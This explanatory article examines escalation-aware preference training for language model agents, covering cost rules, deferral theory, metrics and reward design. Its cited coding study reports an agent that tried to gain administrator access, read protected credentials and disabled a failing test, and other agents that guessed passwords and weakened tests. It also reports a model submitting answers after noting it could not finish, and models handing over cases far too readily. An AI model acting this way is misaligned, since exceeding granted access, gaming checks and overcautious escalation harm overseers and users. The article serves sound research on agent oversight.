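# Escalation-aware preference optimisation for language model agents: what it is meant to fix and when it shows no effect

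## The choice between acting and escalating

Escalation-aware preference optimisation is a way of training a language model agent to hand a case to a person when the case calls for it, and to deal with the case itself when it does not. A language model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps. At each step the model picks an action, usually a call to a tool such as a search engine or an email account, reads the result and picks the next one. Some agents have a tool that ends their own work on a case and passes it to a human. Using that tool is escalation. (The word has nothing to do here with privilege escalation in computer security, or with the escalation of a conflict.)

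Preference training uses examples that each contain a prompt and two responses, one marked as better, and makes the better response relatively more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this without a separate model to score the responses (*The Reasoning Trap*, 2025). Sarkar (2026) introduced the term "escalation-aware DPO" in *Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI* for DPO on pairs meant to teach an agent when to answer and when to defer. Sarkar saw no measurable change from it in a very small trial.

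Sarkar's agent answers questions about the rulebook of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. It has four tools, which search the rules, attach a citation, give a final answer, or defer to a qualified human. Suppose a client writes that she is about to put her savings into a fund and wants the firm to guarantee her 6% a year. The agent could look up the rules on how firms must describe risk and return, and write a reply. Even if the reply were careful and correct, the client might read a sentence in it as a promise, which the firm would then have to honour or explain to the regulator. Sarkar lists demands for a guarantee among five kinds of request that the agent should escalate.

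### The cost rule

Why escalate that request and not every request? DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, treat the choice as a comparison of two costs. If the agent escalates, a person has to spend time on the case, at a labour cost c_l. If the agent acts and gets it right, there is no cost. If it acts and gets it wrong, the cost is c_w, which DiSorbo and Ju assume is larger than c_l. Let p be the probability that the agent is right. Then:

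- expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × c_w
- cost of escalating = c_l

Escalating is cheaper when c_l is less than (1 − p) × c_w. Dividing both sides by c_w and rearranging gives the rule:

**escalate when p < 1 − c_l/c_w**

If a wrong reply to the guarantee request costs ten times as much as a compliance officer's time, then c_w = 10 and c_l = 1, and the threshold is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. An agent with an 85% chance of being right faces an expected cost of 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 if it replies and a cost of 1 if it escalates, so it should escalate. At 95%, the expected cost of replying falls to 0.5, so it should reply.

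Now suppose that a colleague inside the firm asks the same agent to define a term, and will check the reply before using it. A mistake would only be an annoyance, so c_w = 2, while c_l is still 1. The threshold drops to 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. The agent is still 85% likely to be right, so replying has an expected cost of 0.15 × 2 = 0.3. This is less than c_l, so it should reply. The agent's knowledge and confidence are the same in both cases, but the correct decision changes because a mistake does less harm. There is therefore no single level of confidence at which all agents should escalate, and a training set that rewards caution everywhere will teach agents the wrong decision in cases where mistakes do little harm.

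Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, trace the rule to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that may decline to classify. Declining carries a fixed penalty λ and a mistake carries a penalty of 1, so the classifier should answer when the probability of its best guess is at least 1 − λ. Setting λ to c_l/c_w gives the threshold above.

The rule requires the agent's estimate of p to be calibrated, meaning that the agent is right in about 85% of the cases where it estimates 85%. DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in the estimate moves the effective threshold by the same amount in the other direction, and that expected cost rises with the size of the bias. If the right threshold is 0.9, an agent that overestimates its chance of being right by 0.1 escalates only when its true chance is below 0.8. On a guarantee request where its true chance is 82%, it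 estimates 92% and replies, at an expected cost of 1.8, when escalating would have cost 1. An agent that underestimates its chance by 0.1 escalates whenever its true chance is below 1.0.

An agent may answer too often because it overrates its own accuracy, or because its threshold for answering is too low for the stakes. In both cases, an observer sees only that the agent replied when it should not have. The remedies differ because moving the threshold changes how many cases the agent escalates, while a better estimate of p, the probability that its answer is correct, changes which ones.

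Timing also matters, because an agent makes a decision at every step and some steps cannot be undone, whereas DiSorbo and Ju model a single decision. Lin and colleagues point out that handing a case over is most useful before the agent commits itself and may become less useful with each side effect afterwards. If the compliance agent has already emailed the client a sentence that sounds like a promise, the officer who receives the case also has to deal with a dispute. Two cases can carry the same risk of failure, and so fall on the same side of the threshold on p, even though a person could still do much more about one than the other.

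### When the expert can also be wrong

DiSorbo and Ju define the right answer as whatever the human would have decided. This is sensible for predicting which of two films a user will prefer, as in one of their data sets. But it also counts a compliance officer's decision as right even when the officer has made a mistake.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, dropped the assumption and called the resulting problem "learning to defer". Deferral means passing a case to another decision-maker, and escalation by an agent during a task is one kind. In their example, a model screens for melanoma and can pass cases to a doctor. The model is poor at spotting melanomas that lack pigment, so a rule based on its own confidence would pass those on. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should make the call despite its low confidence. For illnesses the doctor knows well,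 the model should pass cases on more readily than its own uncertainty would suggest. Madras and colleagues also show that the older approach, with a fixed penalty for every case passed on, is the special case in which the expert's expected loss is the same on every example.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the optimal rule for the case where every error costs the same and asking is free: defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best guess. They allow for a cost of asking as well. In the notation used above, let q be the probability that the human is right. Escalating then costs c_l + (1 − q) × c_w, because the firm pays for the officer's time and still bears the risk of the officer's mistake. Setting this against (1 − p) × c_w gives:

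**escalate when q − p > c_l/c_w**

If the human is always right, q = 1 and the first rule comes back. Otherwise what counts is the expert's advantage over the agent, and that advantage need not be largest where the agent is least sure. Keep c_w = 10 and c_l = 1, so that the advantage must exceed 0.1, and compare two requests (the probabilities are invented for the purpose):

| Request | Agent right (p) | Officer right (q) | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of escalating |
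|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee a return | 0.80 | 0.98 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Predict what the regulator will do next year | 0.50 | 0.55 | 5.0 | 5.5 |

The agent is far less certain about the prediction than about the guarantee, but escalating the prediction loses money because the officer is guessing too. The agent should therefore escalate only the guarantee. Sarkar's scheme would send both to a person, since its list of requests to escalate also includes predictions of the regulator's behaviour. This is defensible, because a firm may want a named person to answer for a prediction even if that person is no better at making it. The reason for escalating is then accountability, which neither formula includes.

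The expert's strengths also affect how the model should be trained. The obvious method is to train the model to be as accurate as possible, estimate its confidence and the expert's separately, and let the more confident of the two decide. Mozannar and Sontag give a toy example where this fails. The data fall into two groups, the expert is perfect on the larger one, and the model can only separate classes with a straight line. A model trained on all the data separates the classes poorly in both groups, but if it is trained only on the smaller group and the expert handles the rest, the combined system does as well as any could. Lin and colleagues summarise the paper as showing that common confidence-based losses are inconsistent, meaning that they can miss the best rule even with unlimited data. Mozannar and Sontag's own criticism of the method above is narrower. They say it is consistent in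 principle but fails when the model is too limited to fit all the data at once.

The expert can also be another model. In *ReDAct* (2026), a small language model defers single steps of a task to a larger one when its uncertainty is high. The same arithmetic applies, except that the price of running the larger model replaces the officer's time.

### Escalation, abstention and clarification

Both ways of handling the request for a prediction have an expected cost of 5 or more. If the firm would lose less by telling the client that it does not make predictions, it should do that and stop. This is abstention, in which the agent declines to answer or act, whether or not anyone else takes over the case. In escalation, someone else takes over, so the client can still expect an answer.

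Clarification is different because the agent asks a person for missing information and keeps control of the task. If the client had asked only whether "the fund" was suitable for her, the agent might have asked which fund she meant and carried on. Lin and colleagues describe a rule under which the agent chooses the question expected to remove the most uncertainty about what the user wants, and asks it only if the gain outweighs the disruption. Asking the client a question would not help much with the guarantee request, because she has been clear and nothing she could add would allow the agent to promise her 6%.

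Published work does not use "abstention", "clarification" and "escalation" consistently. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, a benchmark of tasks on which agents should sometimes hold back, count both refusals and requests for clarification as abstention. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, use "selective escalation" to describe clarification. They measure whether a coding or database agent asks a simulated colleague for a missing detail and then finishes the job. The distinction matters when applying results from one setting to another, because an agent that has learned to ask good questions about a vague specification may never have seen a task it should abandon.

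### Counting escalations

Two measures describe how well an agent escalates. Escalation recall is the share of the cases calling for escalation that the agent does escalate. Escalation precision is the share of its escalations that were called for. Suppose the compliance agent handles 100 requests, of which 25 call for a person:

| | Agent escalates | Agent acts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case calls for escalation | 20 | 5 | 25 |
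| Case does not | 10 | 65 | 75 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Recall is 20/25 = 0.80, and precision is 20/30 = 0.67. Five clients received replies that should have come from a person, and the officer reviewed ten requests that did not need escalating.

An agent that escalates all 100 requests has a recall of 25/25 = 1.00. Its precision is 0.25, the proportion of requests that needed escalation, and the officer does as much work as before the firm had an agent. Recall alone is therefore not evidence that training has worked, because a model can get a perfect score by escalating every request regardless of its content.

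The costs here assume that each of the five missed cases ends in a mistake and that the agent handles the other 65 correctly. If an escalation costs c_l = 1 and a mistake costs c_w = 10, the agent in the table costs 30 + 50 = 80, compared with 100 for always escalating and 250 for never escalating. With c_w = 2, the agent costs 40, always escalating costs 100 and never escalating costs 50, so never escalating is better than always escalating. Once a mistake costs more than 14 times the officer's time, the firm would do better to send every case to the officer than to use the agent.

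Benchmark designers have found different ways to stop an agent that always acts or always escalates from scoring well. Trinh and colleagues use the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either one is low. In their example, an agent asks 50 questions to uncover 80% of the gaps in a task, so its precision is 8% and its combined score is 14.5%. The mean penalises constant escalation less when many cases should be escalated. An agent that escalates all 100 requests would score 0.40, against 0.73 for the agent in the table. Liu and colleagues use a stricter test. They build tasks in pairs that differ in a single detail, so that acting is right in one version and holding back is right in the other, and they give credit only when the agent gets both right. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random without reading the task cannot get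 above 25%. Neither score includes c_w and c_l, so a high score does not establish that the agent's threshold suits the firm that uses it.

All of these figures depend on who decides which cases call for escalation. Under the cost rule, the answer varies with the agent, because p is the agent's own chance of being right. Sarkar attaches the label to the task, so it stays the same whichever model is answering. The difference matters little for the guarantee request. It matters more when an ordinary question about the rules is labelled as one to answer but a weak model usually gets it wrong. If the model escalates because it is likely to be wrong, it follows the cost rule, but its measured precision falls.

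## The failures it is meant to fix

### Acting when unsure

Even without escalation training, a language model hands some cases to a human and keeps others, so it has an implicit threshold for escalating. DiSorbo and Ju measured that threshold in eight models, two from each of four families. They used records of real outcomes and decisions: whether a guest kept or cancelled a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether crd-workers labelled a Wikipedia comment as toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. Each model predicted the outcome, saw its own prediction, and then chose whether to implement it or escalate to a human.

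In the main test, the prompt also included a hint that indicated how likely a prediction was to be right, for instance that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. With this hint, DiSorbo and Ju could separate a model's willingness to act from its estimate of its own ability.

Every model escalated less often as the stated accuracy went up, but the models started from very different escalation rates. DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and call the accuracy at which the line crosses 50% the model's implicit threshold. Under the cost rule, a threshold of τ is right when a mistake costs 1/(1 − τ) times as much as an escalation. The last column gives this ratio for each model.

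| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of a mistake, in escalations, that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its cases even if it were certain to be right. At the other end, if Qwen3.5-9B behaved the same way on the guarantee request, where a mistake is ten times as bad as taking up the officer's time, it would usually reply even with only a 60% chance of being right. The expected loss from replying would then be 4, against 1 for escalating.

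None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because DiSorbo and Ju had not told the models how serious a mistake would be. But they show how much a firm's escalation policy depends on its choice of model. Replacing Qwen3.5-9B with the larger Qwen3.5-397B would raise the firm's threshold by 25 points, while replacing GPT-5-nano with the larger GPT-5-mini would lower it by 38, so model size does not predict the direction of the change. The thresholds are also rough, because several models escalated more at some higher accuracies than at lower ones.

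A model may also act too readily because it overestimates its own accuracy. To estimate this, DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint about accuracy and measured how often the model escalated. For example, if a model escalated 30% of the time without a hint, and had also escalated 30% of the time when told its accuracy was 85%, they would take 85% as its estimate of its own accuracy. This assumes that a given level of confidence leads to the same escalation rate with and without a hint. They made 304 such comparisons, each for one model on one type of case, and the model was overconfident in 201.

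The models' average estimates of their own accuracy ran from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was 75% to 80%. These averages can hide large errors in both directions. GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% and was right 78% of the time, but it underestimated itself by as much as 38 points on loans and overestimated itself by as much as 27 points on toxic comments.

Overconfidence did not coincide with a low threshold. Mixtral 8x7B gave the highest estimates of its own accuracy but still escalated most of the time, while GPT-5-mini underestimated its accuracy on most types of case and had the lowest threshold.

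### Carrying on after the evidence is in

Predicting a loan decision takes one step. In a longer task, an agent may start with good reason to act and lose that reason along the way. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied this in coding agents, using 102 solvable repair tasks and introducing twelve faults into the environment around the code. Six of the faults need outside help, such as a disk that the agent cannot write to. Three prevent the agent from testing its repair but still let it edit the code, and two go away if the agent tries again. In the twelfth, the reported bug is already absent.

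For each lasting fault, Chen and colleagues wrote down what an agent must have seen before it has sufficient evidence. A program then checked each run against that list. In simplified notation, the evidence is sufficient at

**t\* = the first step t at which F(t) × D(t) × R(t) = 1**

F becomes 1 when the expected error has occurred enough times in a row. If the agent loses its connection to the environment, that takes three errors, because the temporary version of the same fault produces two and then clears. D becomes 1 when a tool's output has shown the cause. R is always 1 unless the fault is a missing software package, in which case it becomes 1 after an attempt to install the package has failed.

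In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a bug in a folder that belonged to the system administrator. By step 5, the agent had tried to make the edit, looked up the folder's owner and tried to change the permissions, and the system had blocked both attempted changes. Chen and colleagues place t\* at that step. The agent kept retrying the edit, tried to gain administrator access and to read protected credentials, and disabled the failing test. It stopped only after using all 80 of its steps.

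Over-persistence means continuing in this way after t\* when only outside help can restore progress. Chen and colleagues count the tool calls after t\* and record whether the agent uses up its budget. Premature handoff means stopping before t\*, or giving up on a temporary fault without retrying. After t\*, the agent's chance of success is close to zero, although the rules for t\* do not prove that a repair is impossible. At such low odds, the cost rule favours escalation whenever a mistake costs more than a person's time, so the agent does not need to judge its threshold precisely.

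Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted the tasks. On faults that needed outside help, they collected sufficient evidence in 98.6% of runs, usually early. Chen and colleagues then added a tool for escalating to a human, told the agents to use it for lasting faults they could not fix, and repeated the runs. The figures below cover pairs of runs in which the agent had sufficient evidence both times.

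| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Mean step at which evidence was sufficient | 7.51 | 7.52 |
| Mean tool calls after that step | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Agent ended the run within ten steps | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Run reached its limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Unsafe request after that step | 3.89% | 0.68% |

The unsafe requests included guessing passwords and weakening tests. When agents lacked the tool, every unsafe request that Chen and colleagues detected came from an agent that already had sufficient evidence. The first row of the table is the most informative for training. The agents found the cause of the problem as quickly without the tool as with it, so the improvement came from what they did afterwards. Even without the tool, they could honestly finish a task by marking the repair as unverified.

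The tool and the instruction were introduced at the same time, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Much of the over-persistence went away without any training. A fair test of preference training should therefore start from an agent that already has the tool and the instruction.

The models responded very differently. Kimi K2.5 had run to its limit in 87% of runs, and the tool cut this by 73 percentage points. Qwen3-Coder-30B escalated in only 20% of runs and otherwise tended to declare the task complete but unverified. For this model, Chen and colleagues added a monitor, a program that watches for the pattern of evidence and reminds the agent to review what it can still do. The reminder contained only information the agent had already seen. On a separate set of 102 tasks, the monitor raised the escalation rate from 16.3% to 42.5%. When an escalation led to the fault being removed,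 the agent could resume work, and the share of tasks it repaired rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

An agent can escalate in time and still give the human a poor account of the case. Chen and colleagues had another model rate 3,149 of the agents' handover notes, and it rated 74% sufficient to act on. Nearly all the notes named the obstacle and the help needed, but 36% did not make clear what the agent had already done or checked. All of these handovers would count as successes when measuring escalation recall.

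### Not noticing that something is missing

Unlike a locked folder, a gap in the instructions produces no error message, so an agent can guess and finish the job without ever detecting that it guessed. Trinh and colleagues built HiL-Bench around such gaps. Each of its 300 tasks has three to five of them, which can be missing values, ambiguous requests or conflicting instructions. The agent cannot resolve them from the materials it has, so it must ask.

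Four models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when given every detail, but only 5% to 39% when they had to ask for missing details. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the missing details, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 61%. Later models still had this problem. On a leaderboard of ten models, the best result across coding and database tasks was 29%, from GPT-5.5.

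Many gaps in a request become visible only during the work. Trinh and colleagues found that Claude identified 61% of the gaps when it could look at the database, but only 11% when it could just read the task description and ask questions. An agent that reviews a request only at the start will therefore miss most of what it needs to ask.

To find out why agents do not ask, Trinh and colleagues had a language model sort more than 3,600 failed runs by type of failure. The two GPT models mostly acted on false beliefs. In one task, the notes stated that the database had no column called "economic_resilience", but GPT-5.4 used it in its query as a measure of "stable economic conditions". On database tasks, false beliefs accounted for 76% to 89% of these models' reasoning failures, whether or not they could ask. The option to ask made little difference because the models rarely detected a need to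 ask.

Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it could not complete the task, then submitted an answer anyway. Trinh and colleagues report this in 45% of its "alignment" failures (pursuing the wrong goal or inventing information), though the sample is small, at 9 of 20 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, compared with 1.0 and 1.7 for the GPT models, but only 36% of its questions addressed a real gap.

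The sorting is somewhat uncertain. The judging model gave nearly the same labels when it repeated the exercise, but it could be consistently wrong, and the researchers checked only samples by hand. If the labels are roughly right, a single remedy will not suit all of these models. Teaching a model to prefer asking when it is unsure could help if it detects its uncertainty but acts anyway, and would help much less if it detects none. Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to get a smaller model to ask better questions, so training can reduce the weakness.

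### Handing over too early

Four of the eight models that DiSorbo and Ju tested had thresholds of 91% or more. If a mistake is four times as bad as an escalation, the right threshold is 75%. An agent with a 90% chance of being right should then act, because the expected loss is 0.4 from acting and 1 from escalating. On their fitted lines, all four models would send at least half of such cases to a person, so training that only encouraged escalation would make them worse.

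A high escalation rate is not always a mistake. DiSorbo and Ju also asked six of the models whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash, and every one escalated at least 68% of the time, with or without a hint about its accuracy. They consider this appropriate because such dilemmas have no objectively correct answer. The models may have escalated because of the kind of decision, much as Sarkar would send every request for a guarantee to a person.

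The escalation tool in the coding study also caused some handovers that were clearly too early. In ten of 816 runs with a connection fault that clears after two failed calls, the agent escalated without having changed any code. Nine of the ten came from GPT-5.6 Terra, which did this in about one in eleven of its runs with this fault. Chen and colleagues had given every model the same tool and instruction. These greatly helped the models that otherwise would not stop, but Terra had much less to gain because it had never used up its budget on the lasting faults. Training pairs could also cause early handovers if their balance of escalating and acting suited one model and not another.

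### The suspected cause

Agents may escalate too little because they were trained on answer quality. If every training pair compares a better answer with a worse one, escalation never appears as the better response, and the model may learn to answer whatever it is asked. Sarkar proposed this as a failure of answer-quality DPO, which uses pairs that rank answers and do not target the choice between answering and escalating. Chen and colleagues blame over-persistence on training that rewards agents for completing tasks. Trinh and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give a lucky guess the same score as an answer the agent has checked with someone.

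Chen and Trinh and their colleagues infer from the behaviour of finished models that training on answers suppresses escalation, but not all finished models fit this explanation. Half of DiSorbo and Ju's models hand over readily, which would be odd if such training always suppressed escalation strongly. Training might still have lowered these models' escalation rates from an even higher level. Testing this would require comparing the same model before and after training.

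Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, made that comparison for calibration. They trained three copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on the same material, drawn from seven benchmarks of reading, common sense, news classification, arithmetic and trivia. One copy had supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce correct responses. Another had DPO, and the third had GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the better of several attempts at a question. For multiple-choice questions, they took the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

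They expected supervised fine-tuning to do best, because its loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. DPO rewards a model for widening the gap between the chosen and the rejected response, and nothing in that goal keeps the probabilities themselves at the right level. The averages over the seven benchmarks were:

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
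| Before training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. AUROC is the chance that a correct answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable, but the averages only partly support this. Both methods reduced calibration error, though far less than supervised fine-tuning did. Xie and colleagues attribute this reduction to higher accuracy, because a model that is almost always certain looks better calibrated when it is right more often. Only DPO lowered AUROC, and nearly all of the drop came from arithmetic, where AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. The model gets only about 6%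 of the arithmetic wrong, so that figure depends on few errors. The starting model had also already been trained with GRPO, so the comparison cannot show how its original reinforcement learning affected its calibration.

The rejected responses in the DPO pairs were crude. For multiple-choice and yes/no questions, Xie and colleagues picked a wrong option at random. For arithmetic and trivia, they used an empty response, so the model learned to prefer a correct answer to no answer. No pair ranked giving no answer, or handing the question to someone else, above a wrong answer. Pairs made from two plausible answers might affect confidence differently.

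The spread of a model's confidence scores also affects escalation. Xie and colleagues let the model look up documents whenever its confidence fell below a threshold, a choice similar to escalating. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased lookups on trivia questions only from 25% to 31%, because almost all of its scores were close to 0 or 1. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased lookups from 2% to 84%. A firm that relied on the starting model's confidence could barely adjust how often it escalated to suit how serious a mistake would be.

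The DPO copy also gave scores close to 0 or 1, but this would not always have made it escalate less. With a threshold of 0.5, it would have escalated between 40% and 50% of the trivia questions, compared with about 30% before training. But on the common-sense questions, DPO raised the average confidence of the least confident tenth of answers from 0.79 to 0.90, although only 45% of them were correct. A threshold between 0.79 and 0.90 would therefore probably have caught fewer mistakes.

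Losing calibration makes it plausible that models escalate less often, but does not show that they do. Xie and colleagues gave their models no way to escalate. Even if they had, a model's confidence may not determine what it does, since DiSorbo and Ju found that models' self-estimates were largely independent of their escalation thresholds. Testing whether answer-quality training reduces escalation requires counting escalations before and after it. Sarkar did this in two small runs, and escalation recall fell in one and rose in the other.

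## How the training pairs are built

If agents answer too much because escalation never wins in their training pairs, the remedy is to add pairs in which it does. Sarkar makes pairs from the agent's own attempts at a task, in four steps:

1. Take a task with a should-escalate label, which is either true or false.
2. Let the agent attempt the task several times. A language model picks its words partly at random, so some attempts may end in an answer and others in an escalation.
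3. Give each attempt a score, R.
4. Pair a high-scoring attempt with a low-scoring one. The high-scoring attempt becomes the chosen response and the other becomes the rejected response.

An attempt includes everything the agent did, from its searches to its final answer or escalation. The table shows two invented pairs for the compliance agent.

| | Escalation chosen | Answer chosen |
|---|---|---|
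| Request | A client wants the firm to guarantee her 6% a year | A colleague asks what the rulebook means by "retail client" |
| Should escalate? | Yes | No |
| Chosen attempt | Searches the rules, then passes the request to the compliance officer with a note that the client wants a promise about returns | Searches the rules, cites the definition and explains it |
| Rejected attempt | Searches the rules, cites the one on fair and clear communication, and replies that the firm expects about 6% but cannot promise it | Searches the rules, finds the definition, and passes the question to the compliance officer anyway |

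If every pair favoured the same choice, whether escalating or answering, the model could satisfy them all by making that choice on every request. With pairs in both directions, the model has to use something in the request to tell the two cases apart. *The Reasoning Trap* also uses both kinds, with some pairs where the preferred response admits that a tool is missing and others where the rejected response refuses a task the agent could have done.

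The second step can fail when the agent replies to the guarantee request in every attempt, because both responses in the pair will then be replies and the better-written one will win. The agent learns from that pair how to write a better answer rather than when to escalate, even though the task has an escalation label. The best of a poor set of attempts may also be a weak example to learn from. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that the results of DPO depend mainly on the quality of the chosen responses and much less on the rejected ones.

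The missing escalation then has to come from somewhere else, and who writes it matters. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two kinds of refusals for a small language model's safety pairs, some written by people and others produced by the model itself when instructed to refuse. The human refusals used wording that was improbable under the model, and training on them made it refuse too often and forget other skills. Training on its own refusals did not have these side effects. A developer could likewise instruct the agent to escalate, keep the attempt, and remove the instruction from the training prompt.

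Length is another difficulty, because a handover may take 40 words and a cited reply 200. If most pairs favour escalation, the model may just learn to prefer short responses. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter that drops any pair where one answer is more than 1.5 times as long as the other, but that would remove most pairs that set a brief escalation against a full reply. It would be better to have the agent write a proper handover note, which the officer needs anyway.

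### Scoring the attempts

Sarkar scores an attempt with this reward:

**R = w_v R_v + w_c R_c − λ · 1[guardrail violation]**

R_v is the average of four signals that a program can check:

- **Citation validity:** the share of the cited provisions that exist in the rulebook.
- **Grounding:** how far the words of the answer overlap with the provisions it cites.
- **Schema compliance:** whether the answer has the required format.
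- **Escalation correctness:** 1 if the agent's choice to escalate or not matches the label, and 0 if it does not.

R_c measures how well the attempt follows a sample of 16 written principles, such as treating clients fairly and admitting uncertainty. For each principle, a judge gives 1.0 if the attempt follows it, 0.6 if it partly follows it and 0.3 if it does not. The judge is meant to be a language model, but Sarkar used a simpler heuristic in the experiments. The last term subtracts λ if the attempt breaks a guardrail. Sarkar does not give values for λ or for the weights w_v and w_c.

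Suppose the agent replies to the guarantee request with real citations, wording close to the rules and the right format. The reply scores 1 for each of these and 0 for escalation correctness, because the agent should have escalated. The total is 3 out of 4, so R_v = 0.75.

Suppose that in another attempt the agent escalates at once, without citing anything or writing an answer. It gets 1 for escalation correctness, but there is nothing for the other three signals to measure. Sarkar's paper comes with pseudocode for the reward but does not explain how to score those signals in this case. The table shows the value of R_v under three obvious ways of scoring them. It also includes the colleague's question about a definition, where the agent gives a weak answer that has the right format but cites a provision that does not exist.

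| Signals with nothing to measure | Guarantee: cited reply | Guarantee: bare escalation | Definition: weak answer | Definition: bare escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Count as 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Leave out of the average | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

If they count as 0, the cited reply scores higher than the escalation, and the agent learns from the pair to reply to demands for a guarantee instead of escalating. Citing a real provision before escalating would raise the escalation's score only to 0.50. If they count as 1, the escalation scores higher in the guarantee case, as it should, but it also scores higher than the weak answer in the definition case, which contradicts the label. Leaving them out of the average is the only option that ranks both cases as the labels require.

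Giving escalation correctness more weight can also correct the ranking. Let its weight be e, which is 0.25 in Sarkar's average, and let the other three signals share 1 − e. If missing signals count as 0, the cited reply scores 1 − e and the bare escalation scores e, so the escalation ranks higher only when e is above 0.5.

R_c can bring the problem back. Sarkar says the judge scores the answer "when one is given", which leaves the score of an escalation unclear. If that score is 0 and w_v and w_c are both 1, the escalation totals 1.00, even if the missing signals are left out of the average. The cited reply totals at least 0.75 + 0.3 = 1.05, so it wins even if it follows none of the sampled principles.

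A large enough penalty would reverse this. With the same weights, a reply that partly follows every principle totals 0.75 + 0.6 = 1.35. If missing signals count as 0, the escalation totals 0.25, so λ would have to exceed 1.10.

But the penalty applies only if the reply breaks a guardrail. One guardrail blocks answers without citations, so a reply with citations passes it. Another forces escalation when a request is beyond the agent's competence or too uncertain, but to catch this reply it would have to detect the demand for a guarantee. In Sarkar's two trials with a language model, the guardrails never intervened.

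Sarkar also took half of the escalation-aware pairs from tasks the agent should answer and half from tasks it should escalate. This prevents the error if the label decides which attempt wins and R only ranks attempts that made the right choice. If R still decides the winner, the cited reply could win in every pair from the escalation tasks, even with the equal split. Sarkar's description fits both readings.

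### Where the labels come from

Every score for escalation correctness depends on whether the task is labelled as one to answer or one to escalate. Sarkar used six templates to generate the tasks the agent should answer, including definitions, comparisons and compliance checks. Five more templates generated the tasks it should escalate: requests to structure a client's taxes, demands for a guarantee, predictions of what the regulator will do, requests for a legal opinion, and questions citing rules that do not exist.

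The template determines the label. Sarkar wrote the templates without a compliance professional and did not measure whether different people would agree on the labels. Sarkar says a real deployment would need expert labels, and experts may disagree or change their minds when the rules change.

Some of the labels are disputable. "Does this advert comply with the rules on risk warnings?" could be a compliance check, which the agent should answer, or a request for a legal opinion, which it should escalate. When a client cites a rule that does not exist, the agent could search the rulebook and say it found no such rule, instead of escalating. The escalation-aware training set had only 20 pairs, ten of them escalation pairs. If those ten were spread evenly, each template supplied two, and one badly labelled template would affect a fifth of the escalation pairs.

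*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) labels pairs more carefully, using written rules to decide which response is safer. The system records how it derived each label. A solver, a program that checks logical statements, confirms that no two rules with different verdicts can apply to the same case. The system also lists the combinations of features that no rule covers. For the compliance agent, such checks could expose a conflict between "compliance check" and "legal opinion" if the rules describe requests in enough detail. The checks cannot show that a rule is right, so the study also compared its descriptions of the prompts with those of human raters.

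In Sarkar's case, labelling what the agent did is simple because it either uses the escalation tool or does not. Without such a tool, a developer has to define escalation. *SCOPE* (2026), a study that turns written policies into automatic checks, counts a transfer to a human or a support ticket for a specialist as escalation, but not a refusal, a clarifying question or a phone number for the customer to call. A looser definition would credit the agent for turning the customer away.

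A developer can also set labels by accuracy instead of by subject. When DiSorbo and Ju trained a model to escalate, the correct choice depended on both the accuracy hint in each prompt and the penalty for a mistake. The hint gave the accuracy of a decision tree, a simple statistical model trained on the same records, not the language model's own accuracy.

For the compliance agent, a developer could measure the agent's accuracy by having it answer each question 20 times and having an expert mark the answers. If it were right 17 times, p would be 0.85. The label would be "escalate" for a client, where the threshold was 0.9, and "answer" for a colleague, where it was 0.5. This would take far more expert time than using a template. The labels would also have to change if training made the agent more accurate, and they would miss cases that need a named person to take responsibility.

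### Learning a phrase instead of uncertainty

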